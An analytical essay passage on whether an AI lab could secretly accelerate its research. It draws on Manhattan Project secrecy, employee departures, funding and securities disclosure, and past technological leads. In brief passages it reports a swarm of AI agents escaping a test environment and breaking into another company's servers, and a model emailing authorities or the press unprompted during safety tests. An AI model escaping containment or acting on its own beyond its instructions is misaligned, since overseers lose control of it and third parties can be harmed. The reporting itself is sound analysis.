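The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, while open-weight developers match a closed model in four to eight months. Released AI models do spread faster than the bomb did, but comparing these figures overstates the difference because the Soviet lag is counted from the first test and the AI lag from public release. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a four-month lag becomes seven, and CAISI's eight months becomes eleven. Followers may also use their models privately before releasing them, which offsets part of this correction. If the follower waits one month,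 the seven-month lag falls to six. Outsiders have no good measurements of either delay, and they can't calculate the usual lag for a model that a lab never releases because there is no release date to count from.

The British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb reached Moscow nearly eight years before the first Soviet test, so information was not especially slow to spread in the 1940s. Much of the delay came because the Soviets first ignored the information and then had to build reactors and processing plants. An AI lab already has its chips, which is the best reason to expect AI advances to spread quickly. Even so, Epoch AI supposes that a new training run might take three months if the lab knew at once exactly what to do. A lab with a tenth of the computing power will also take longer to test what it has heard and can't run the result on the same scale.

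The case for fast diffusion is much weaker for research methods. A lab may speed up its work through internal agents, training recipes and ways of organising experiments, none of which it needs to sell. Rivals can't distil a method they have no access to, or learn from a product launch that it exists. They have to steal it, hire someone who knows it or rediscover it without a hint, which took the outside cryptographers years. AI researchers may well be faster, since so many people are working on similar problems. But the lag of open-weight models is not evidence that they are, because a rival could match every model a lab releases within months and still not know how the lab produces them so quickly.

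## How many people must know

A lab's staff are much closer to its research than any rival, so many people expect that too many employees would know about a large AI speed-up for it to stay secret for long. Employees would expose it only if the work needs many people, those people understand what they see, some of them tell outsiders, and the outsiders believe them. The Manhattan Project is a good test of the first two conditions, since it employed far more people than any AI lab and kept its purpose from most of them.

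### Half a million workers

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but many workers soon quit or lost their jobs. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, construction workforce turnover averaged 20% a month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Given the peak employment figure, at least roughly 360,000 of them had left by then, and they still had whatever knowledge they had gained of the project.

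Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project knew very little about it. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees could have only the classified information their jobs required. They worked in small teams and could not discuss or inspect other teams' work. Officials split up the plants' blueprints so that no one saw much of the design, and they divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant got a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* describes a man who asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret.

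By Wellerstein's figures, Los Alamos and its related operations employed a couple of thousand people at most, or under 2% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. That is only a rough guide to how many people knew the project's purpose, because some people at Los Alamos didn't know it and some scientists and officials elsewhere did. Still, the size of a payroll is a poor measure of how many people could give a secret away.

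Rumours got out anyway. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and Tennessee newspapers reported secret work there on a weapon that might end the war. The following March, a Cleveland reporter used gossip in Santa Fe to piece together a story about a mystery town of scientists, as Wellerstein said on the radio station WQXR. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve* reports that the project caught about 1,500 minor leakers, while the real spies went unsuspected. Security officials had never thought total secrecy likely and concentrated on protecting the useful details. Wartime censors persuaded editors to withdraw stories before they spread far.

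### Scientists who wanted to talk

The research was harder to divide up than the factory work. General Groves first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but backed down when many of the people he needed objected. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on free discussion within the laboratory and held a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the overall project. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians.

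The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that following the secrecy rules was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, said that dividing up the information did not work very well because important matters leaked through anyway. But these scientists mostly wanted to talk to each other rather than to the public. By early 1944 most of the project's staff had accepted the rules as unavoidable, and after the war the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army had needed to be unrelenting.

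AI research is more like Los Alamos than the uranium plants. A plant operator could keep a needle within its limits without knowing what the machine did, but a researcher choosing the next experiment has to know how the last one turned out.

### What lab employees know, and where they take it

Everyone at a frontier lab knows what it is trying to build. Many employees use its internal models every day, so they would probably notice a large improvement. But they may not know how much faster the whole lab is moving. Even Anthropic's staff, who had far better data than outsiders, disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

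Automation may also make the work harder for people to follow. In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam to a Senate subcommittee. Selsam had written that researchers and engineers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world", and that he himself barely looked at raw code any more (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Employees can therefore report whether a lab has sped up more reliably than they can report by how much.

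AI researchers are also free to change employers. California law voids almost all non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave one lab and immediately join a competitor. The researcher may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but will still remember which approaches worked. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic was losing about 11% of them a year and OpenAI about 18%. Hanford lost a larger share of its construction workers every month, but very few of those workers knew anything secret.

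Some researchers have worked at several labs. Tomek Korbak went from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Others start new companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and some of Thinking Machines Lab's founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The rules differ outside California. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. During a one-year non-compete, a lab with an acceleration factor of 2 would make two ordinary years of progress before its former employee could join a rival.

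Most people who change jobs do not intend to reveal anything, and what they do pass on goes to a competitor, so the public may learn nothing from it.

A company also lacks the powers of a government at war. At Los Alamos, the Army read residents' mail and, until autumn 1944, let them leave the immediate area only in emergencies. When investigators found employees of a Berkeley laboratory passing information to the Soviet Union, the laboratory discharged them and the Army drafted some into jobs where it could watch them. An AI lab can dismiss or sue employees, but it can't confine or draft them. Its background checks are also weaker, although Groves made an exception to the Army's in July 1943. He ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared despite a security officer's warning about his Communist associations, because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

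### If fewer people do the research

The argument that too many people would know depends on research continuing to need many people. If AI agents take over most of it, a lab might need only a small group to set goals and judge results. Kokotajlo compares this group to the board of directors of a company whose employees are all AIs. The agents would not leak secrets by moving to a competitor or talking to reporters.

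The number of people who know about a speed-up could greatly affect the chance of a leak. Suppose that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of telling an outsider in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one tells within the year is over 99% among 1,000 people (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) and under 10% among 20. If the speed-up takes only a few months, the chance is lower still because there is less time for anyone to tell.

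One reply is that labs have not reached this stage. In August 2026 people were still closely involved in about three-quarters of Anthropic's research and development, and new hires had probably added to the speed-up, so a growing staff has seen the acceleration of 2026. Many of them would remember building the automated system even if they no longer worked with it, and could guess its use.

The 20 people in the example would not be a random sample of the 1,000, either. They might be more loyal, or have more money at stake, which would make a leak less likely. But each would know far more than a typical employee does now, so a single leak would reveal more.

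AI agents may also expose a lab even if no person decides to talk. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside investigation followed within weeks. An agent might also report its own developer. In safety tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or the press when it found apparent fraud and its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. This would be a poor safeguard, because labs have good reason to train such behaviour away.

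The counter-argument is a weak description of labs in 2026 but a strong forecast. The number of people who know is likely to fall just as the speed-up becomes more important, and how far it falls depends on how much judgement the labs hand over to their models.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who know something still have to be willing to tell. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it independently.

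OpenAI first said that the three researchers had broken its policies by handling sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. The company also did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

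The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and never in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior people knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

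In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking to The Information, which in September had published an article about one of OpenAI's models. They write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have their own reputations to defend. Nobody has measured the effect on their colleagues. But one of the letter's points holds whoever is right. Employees who don't know what the three researchers did wrong will struggle to tell what they are still allowed to do, and the cautious ones will say less.

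Many lab employees do speak publicly. By the time of the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition calling for the ability to slow AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, takes the petition as unmistakable evidence that many of them expect automated research to accelerate soon. But these are opinions about the future, and OpenAI says it dismissed the three over their handling of information. A hidden acceleration factor is information, so someone who would happily sign a petition may still hesitate to send an outsider the internal chart.

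### Why testimony is not enough

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before 2030. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post drew more than 100 million views within days. Several current Anthropic employees publicly backed him.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action, but their leaders showed little urgency. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. In October, Republican senator Bernie Moreno called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive "panic-inducing". Moreno could not understand how the company could invite Americans to invest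 while telling them its product might lead to their extinction, according to *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026).

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not evidence that he was right. Sincere insiders can misjudge the pace of their own lab, and outsiders can't check a forecast of extinction.

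Dramatic claims about AI are also common, including from the labs. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes one such warning from June. A claim that people would make whether or not it was true should not change anyone's mind much. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a lab is hiding a fivefold speed-up, and that some employee would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it is and 45% of the time if it isn't. After hearing an alarm, the outsider should raise the 5% to only about 9.5%. Suppose the outsider instead obtains dated internal test results showing the speed-up. If such results would surface 50% of the time when the speed-up is real and 1% of the time when it isn't, through forgery or misreading, the probability rises to about 72%.

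Evidence is most convincing when outsiders can check it, as with test results they can repeat or records that agree with an independent source. Soviet scientists trusted the stolen bomb design partly because two spies had delivered matching accounts. But an employee of an AI lab who takes internal records risks dismissal or a lawsuit, and without them can offer only testimony.

Laws that protect people who report to a regulator can ease this problem, and so can outside evaluators, who can examine records that employees are not allowed to publish. But evaluators can vouch only for what a lab lets them see. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue in several incidents, and that METR was allowed to investigate one of them, with six days on the premises.

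## Who pays for secret work, and the pressure to release

People who pay for a program can ask what their money buys, and unlike employees, they can't be fired for asking. Congress paid for the atomic bomb, though almost none of its members knew what they were buying. Frontier labs depend on customers, who want something they can use, and on investors, who are legally entitled to certain facts. Many people therefore expect a lab's need for money to bring its best work into the open.

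### Two billion dollars under vague headings

The US Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated. It also requires a public account of that spending from time to time, but does not specify how detailed it must be. The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, more than 90% of it for factories and the bomb materials they made.

At first, the managers of the American atomic bomb project used money that needed no new vote in Congress. Early research ran on presidential emergency funds and the budget of the government's wartime science office. When the Army took over in 1942, it drew on money Congress had already granted for the Corps of Engineers' general work. The plan President Roosevelt approved that June was estimated to cost $85 million, but by December the estimate had risen to about $400 million.

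The War Department then put the project's needs into its annual budget under headings such as "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". The production heading covered war factories of every kind, so a large figure there surprised nobody. The label was also accurate, since the project was mostly building factories. A wartime law let the Army sign contracts without advertising for bids, so no public tender described the work.

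By early 1944 the Manhattan Project needed roughly $600 million for the coming year, and its leaders doubted that they could get that much through Congress without help from some of its members. They briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. These seven, about 1.3% of the 531 members of Congress, agreed to help get the money approved and to discourage questions from the appropriations committees. Nearly all the other members voted on trust.

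The arrangement secured votes for the project with very little scrutiny. The seven could not consult their staff or outside experts, and had no way to judge whether the project needed $600 million or half as much. When a member of the House Appropriations Committee pressed for an explanation in 1945, the War Department showed him and a few colleagues around Oak Ridge, and they kept quiet too.

Hiding the spending also depended on the war. The federal government spent about $93 billion in fiscal 1945, so $600 million was about two-thirds of 1%. In 1938 the same sum would have been nearly 9% of federal spending, too much to hide under even a vague budget heading.

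### Secret budgets in peacetime

A 1949 law made a similar arrangement permanent for the CIA. The agency could take money from other departments' appropriations, and its director could account for confidential spending just by signing a certificate. In early 1955, before the contract for the first U-2 spy planes was ready, the CIA mailed about $1.25 million to the home of Lockheed's chief designer so that work could begin.

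The Pentagon puts many secret programs in classified annexes to its budget or lists them under code names. For the most sensitive ones, the secretary of defense can restrict briefings to the senior members of the relevant congressional committees. Outsiders can sometimes work out the unlisted total by subtraction. If a military service requests $100 billion and its listed programs add up to $92 billion, the remaining $8 billion is for something it has not listed. But outsiders can't tell whether that money buys satellites, aircraft or both.

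Even when a budget names a secret program, the name may not reveal what the money is for. In 1985 an unclassified budget document mentioned a program called Aurora, and enthusiasts spent years looking for a secret hypersonic spy plane. Ben Rich, who had run Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later wrote that the name referred to funding for the competition to build the B-2 bomber.

Since 2007 the government has published the total budget for its national intelligence agencies, which was $43.5 billion that year, but it has kept the breakdown secret. The public learned how the agencies divided $52.6 billion in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the budget to The Washington Post.

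### What investors have a right to know

An American company that sells shares privately, to wealthy or professional investors, usually has to file only a short notice of how much it raised, and doesn't have to publish its accounts. Large investors can demand figures before they invest, but the company normally requires them to keep those figures confidential. A lab's private backers may therefore know far more than the public, much as the seven legislators did, though the backers can hire experts to check what they are told.

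The main federal rule against securities fraud bars a company from misstating a material fact to investors, or omitting one if the omission makes its other statements misleading. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, that silence alone does not break this rule. A lab therefore doesn't mislead investors about its research pace if it never mentions it, but it may if it calls its progress steady when the pace has just doubled.

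A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, or, in the Court's 1976 wording, if it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court added in 1988 that judges should weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its effect. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that automated research will double the company's value within a year. The expected gain is 20%, which most investors would want to know about. But the test covers only what matters to investors, so a speed-up that endangered the public without affecting the share price could be immaterial.

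A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose much more. It must file a registration statement with audited accounts, important contracts, the main risks, and any known trends likely to affect its results. If the statement is materially false or misleading, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. After listing, the company must publish regular accounts and report certain events within days. Even then, it may keep its training methods secret and black out sensitive contract terms that are not material.

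The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not judged the filing's accuracy or adequacy. Accurate disclosure depends mainly on the company's fear of lawsuits.

### What came out before Anthropic filed

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, but gave no figures. Much was already public because other companies had to disclose their dealings with it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 SEC filings by others that named Anthropic between January and mid-July. One came from SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, that filing revealed a contract under which Anthropic was reportedly paying $1.25 billion a month for computing.

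Forecasts that Anthropic had given to private investors also reached the press. R&D World relayed a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and about $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million, so the projection was about 6% too low on revenue and more than 40% too low on profit. None of these facts about the business showed how fast its research was moving.

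SEC rules also limit how long a draft can stay secret. As AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains, a company must publish its registration statement and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Readers can then compare the versions.

### The October filing and its amendments

Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). The operating loss for that half-year was $693 million, but the net loss was $80.7 billion. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a larger liability for them as the company became more valuable. Revaluations of this kind made up about $72 billion of the net loss and used no cash.

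The accounts in Anthropic's draft S-1 stopped at the end of June. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1* (2026) because he wanted to see whether demand had weakened over the summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too short a time to prepare a full third quarter to the required standard, and predicted that the results would come with the next amendment. They came a week later and showed that growth had slowed, as Marcus suspected, though Anthropic had not hidden this for long.

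The October version also left the total of Anthropic's spending commitments blank. Huxiu added up the separate contracts and reported over $530 billion, while Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. The 2 November amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). About $213.8 billion of that is for arrangements that can be terminated or still have conditions to meet (AdValorem, *Anthropic’s Amended S-1*, 2026).

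Anthropic changed its account of its research even more than its account of its finances. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the relevant passage.

| Date | Main financial news | What Anthropic stated about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Half-year revenue of $16.3 billion | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
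| 2 November | Third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and operating loss of $567 million | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 10 November | – | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |
| 17 November | 825 million shares offered at $70 to $78 | – |

Anthropic's policy counts a doubled pace that the company expects as well as one it has observed, so the company could meet the threshold even if no existing model had. The day before the second amendment, the company had published a safety report stating, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. This was compatible with the statement in the amendment, but someone who read only the safety report would have missed the amendment's more important statement.

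Securities law may explain part of the change in wording. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing security failures as only a possibility when it had already found one. A company that warns it "may not" notice an acceleration has the same problem if it has already failed to notice one.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. This is the best evidence that a stock-market listing can expose facts about research, because investors got the news in a legal document before the company told the public in any other way. It is not conclusive, because the listing may have affected only where and when the admission appeared. METR's assessment came out on 5 November, between the two amendments, and Cotra concluded from it the next day that Anthropic had already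 crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also promised to publish more on the subject soon.

The admission also depended on a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. A lab that had never defined "dramatic acceleration" would have had nothing so definite to report, and could have said in general terms that AI helped its researchers.

Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing does not identify the future models, the amount of acceleration the company expects from them, or the timing. When the company priced its shares on 18 November, buyers knew that it expected the speed-up to pass a factor of 2, but not whether it expected 2.1 or 5. Those two figures would justify very different share prices and levels of alarm.

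Investors like a fast lab, which gives labs a reason to be forthcoming that the Manhattan Project lacked. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that Claude now writes 90% of its own code. Labs therefore tend to disclose flattering measures of activity to raise capital and carefully worded risks to avoid lawsuits, but neither kind of disclosure provides an acceleration factor.

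### Does the need for money force release?

The best argument that Anthropic has to sell access to good models is the size of its bills, which it could not meet for long otherwise. AdValorem reports that $69.8 billion of the company's commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Four quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than those commitments, and the company would also have salaries to pay.

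Without revenue, Anthropic could cover its commitments from savings for about two years. It had about $132 billion in cash, by Huxiu's figures, and then raised another $79 billion before fees by selling some 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Including shares sold by existing holders, the offering came to $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The cash and the proceeds from new shares total $211 billion, but Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of its commitments before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year.

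If research ran at twice its normal speed, a lab would make four years of ordinary progress in the two years before its money ran out. Commercial pressure therefore makes permanent withdrawal from the market very unlikely for a lab this size, but it doesn't rule out a shorter withdrawal. Suppliers and lenders would notice the missing revenue within a quarter or two and ask about it.

Competition adds to the pressure to release. Customers can switch to a rival that ships a better model, and even the richest companies have to raise outside capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. The need to recruit also adds pressure, because labs pay researchers partly in shares, and people who doubt that a lab is near the frontier will not value its shares highly.

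### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence is the usual counterexample. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 and planned to offer no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more in April 2025, reportedly at a valuation of $32 billion.

In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because larger labs use much of their computing power to serve customers. But he conceded that the company's plan might change, partly because the world could benefit from seeing powerful AI before anyone finishes it. Keeping people had also proved hard that year, as his co-founder Daniel Gross had left for Meta in the summer.

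The company shows that investors will pay for AI research they cannot see if they trust the person doing it, but not that they will pay for much of it. Its $3 billion would cover about sixteen days of the payments Anthropic owes over the coming year. A secret lab with that much money could still become important if it found a method that needed far less computing than its rivals use, and Sutskever's investors are betting on something like that.

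### Selling one model and using another

A lab can withhold its strongest model and still earn revenue by selling a weaker one. Customers pay for whatever is best on the market, so the lab only needs to match its rivals' products. The further ahead it is, the more it can hold back without losing sales.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, it gave access to about forty companies. Nine days later it announced Opus 4.7. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's published scores, finds that Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend while Opus 4.7 scored in line with it, so a customer who could use only Opus 4.7 would have seen no acceleration.

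However, Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview. It published the model's scores and many test results but withheld the research behind the jump. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers rather than AI, admitted that it could not substantiate this publicly, and gave outside reviewers more detail. A lab that wanted to conceal its pace could have announced Opus 4.7 without mentioning Mythos Preview.

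Limited access also tends to widen. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems. By 2 June Anthropic was extending the program to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The company expected many competitors to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Once they do, holding such a model back protects the public less and costs the lab more.

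### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and current and former staff of frontier labs. They asked whether companies would release models capable of meaningfully speeding up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The abstract reports a higher figure, that 17 of the 25 expected advanced coding and research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, but this is a weaker prediction because a lab can reserve some systems and still release others.

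| Reasons to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release would help competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Computing is scarce | 10 | Government would intervene | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Outsiders can put it to uses the lab can't | 4 |
| | | The knowledge would spread anyway | 3 |

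The argument from scarce computing deserves the most attention because scarcity could give labs a commercial reason not to release their models. One former frontier-lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries. According to Huxiu's figures, Anthropic took in about $2 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the first half of 2026. If both figures were right, a lab would gain far more by using its chips for research than by using them to serve customers.

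But the $1 million is a guess, and its value is in research ideas, which Anthropic cannot use to pay Google's cloud bill. A startup founder in the study thought people overrate the chance of secret models because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Both arguments can be right at different times, since a lab short of money will sell, while one that has just raised $80 billion can afford to move chips to research.

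The sample is small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal networks and recommendations. They had Claude sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the events of 2026, so they are better as a source of arguments than as a forecast. Mythos Preview fits the cautious middle group best, since Anthropic gave some outsiders access but did not release it to everyone.

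### What each kind of funding exposes

| Fact | Secret appropriation | Private investors | Stock-market listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Known to a few; outsiders may infer part of it | Often leaks | Published |
| Main suppliers | Hidden | Appear in suppliers' own filings | Published |
| General purpose | Hidden | Public | Public |
| Pace of research | Known to a few officials | Perhaps shared in confidence | Broad statements, if material |
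| Methods | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

A stock market listing reveals more about the inputs to a company's research than about its pace, and it reveals even the inputs late. Anthropic published its results for July to September on 2 November, so a change at the start of July could take four months to appear. In that time, a company whose research was accelerated by a factor of 2 would make eight months of ordinary progress.

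Labs also differ in how much they have to disclose. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026), but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that its listing was now expected in 2027. Until OpenAI files publicly, public-market investors will know less about it than about Anthropic. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, but Alphabet reports the lab's costs within a broad category called "Alphabet-level activities", a label about as uninformative to outsiders as "Expediting Production" was. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs inside large technology companies to find it easier to keep models internal, because the companies' other businesses can cover the costs.

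A government could also pay a listed lab to work in secret, because securities law exempts classified information from disclosure. Defence companies already work this way. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aircraft program without telling shareholders what the aircraft was. A lab with such a contract would have to report its profit or loss but could leave out what it had built.

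Cost would be the main obstacle. The entire US national intelligence budget was $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, only slightly more than Anthropic's payments due within a year. To cover one frontier lab's computing in secret, the government would have to hide a sum almost as large as that budget, whereas the Manhattan Project needed less than a hundredth of a wartime budget. The government could much more easily pay for a small classified team inside a lab whose customers and shareholders were already paying for the data centres.

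## Whether a compounding lead still erodes

A lab or government that hides a speed-up usually wants to get ahead and stay there. In AI, a lead is most usefully measured in months of progress at the follower's normal pace. Leads in older technologies mostly shrank, but AI progress can compound, so a lead could help a lab pull further ahead. Whether it does depends on how much the lead speeds up the leader and how fast rivals close the gap.

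### How long earlier leads lasted

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years and one month later.

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, but its length depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, the first full test of a two-stage design, in which an atomic bomb compresses and ignites a separate store of fusion fuel. Mike weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment, too much for any aircraft to carry. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested what it called a hydrogen bomb. A bomber could carry it, but it had a single stage and drew most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb three years after Mike.

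Stealth aircraft, which reflect very little radar, gave the United States a much longer lead. Its F-117 entered service in October 1983, and no rival had a stealth combat aircraft in service until China's J-20 in 2017.

| Technology | United States | First rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb, counting the single-stage device | November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
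| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage design | November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft in service | October 1983 | China, 2017 | about 34 years |

The American atomic lead shrank because the Soviet Union had started its own project before anyone had built a bomb, spies had supplied a design, and Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work. The United States was not speeding up in the meantime, and many scientists left Los Alamos after the war.

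Secrecy explains little of the stealth lead. Part of the mathematics behind the F-117's shape came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, who published a book in 1962 on how radio waves scatter from edges. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971. The Pentagon unveiled the F-117 in November 1988, so rivals knew about the aircraft for most of the 34-year lead. They lacked the money and specialised industry to build one, especially after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. They could also try to counter stealth instead of copying it. In March 1999 a Yugoslav unit shot down an F-117 with a type of missile the Soviet Union had introduced in the early 1960s.

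A long lead may show only that nobody else was trying very hard to catch up. The outside cryptographers who took up to 16 years to match secret discoveries did not know they were behind. Frontier AI labs know they are in a race and spend accordingly, so the atomic bomb is probably the better precedent for how hard rivals will try.

### What the atomic monopoly bought

The United States gained less from its four years as the only nuclear power than many people expected in 1945. It had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade ended in May 1949, after an airlift had supplied the city for almost a year.

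David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the American atomic monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. The monopoly may have prevented Soviet moves that nobody will ever know about. But it did not let the United States dictate terms, partly because Stalin knew the United States was reluctant to use the bomb again.

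### A simple model of a lead

The following model is only an illustration. Its rates are invented, since nobody has measured them. Let L be the lead in months of progress, a the leader's acceleration factor, and d the share of the lead that diffusion closes each month. The follower works at its normal pace. Then:

dL/dt = (a − 1) − d × L

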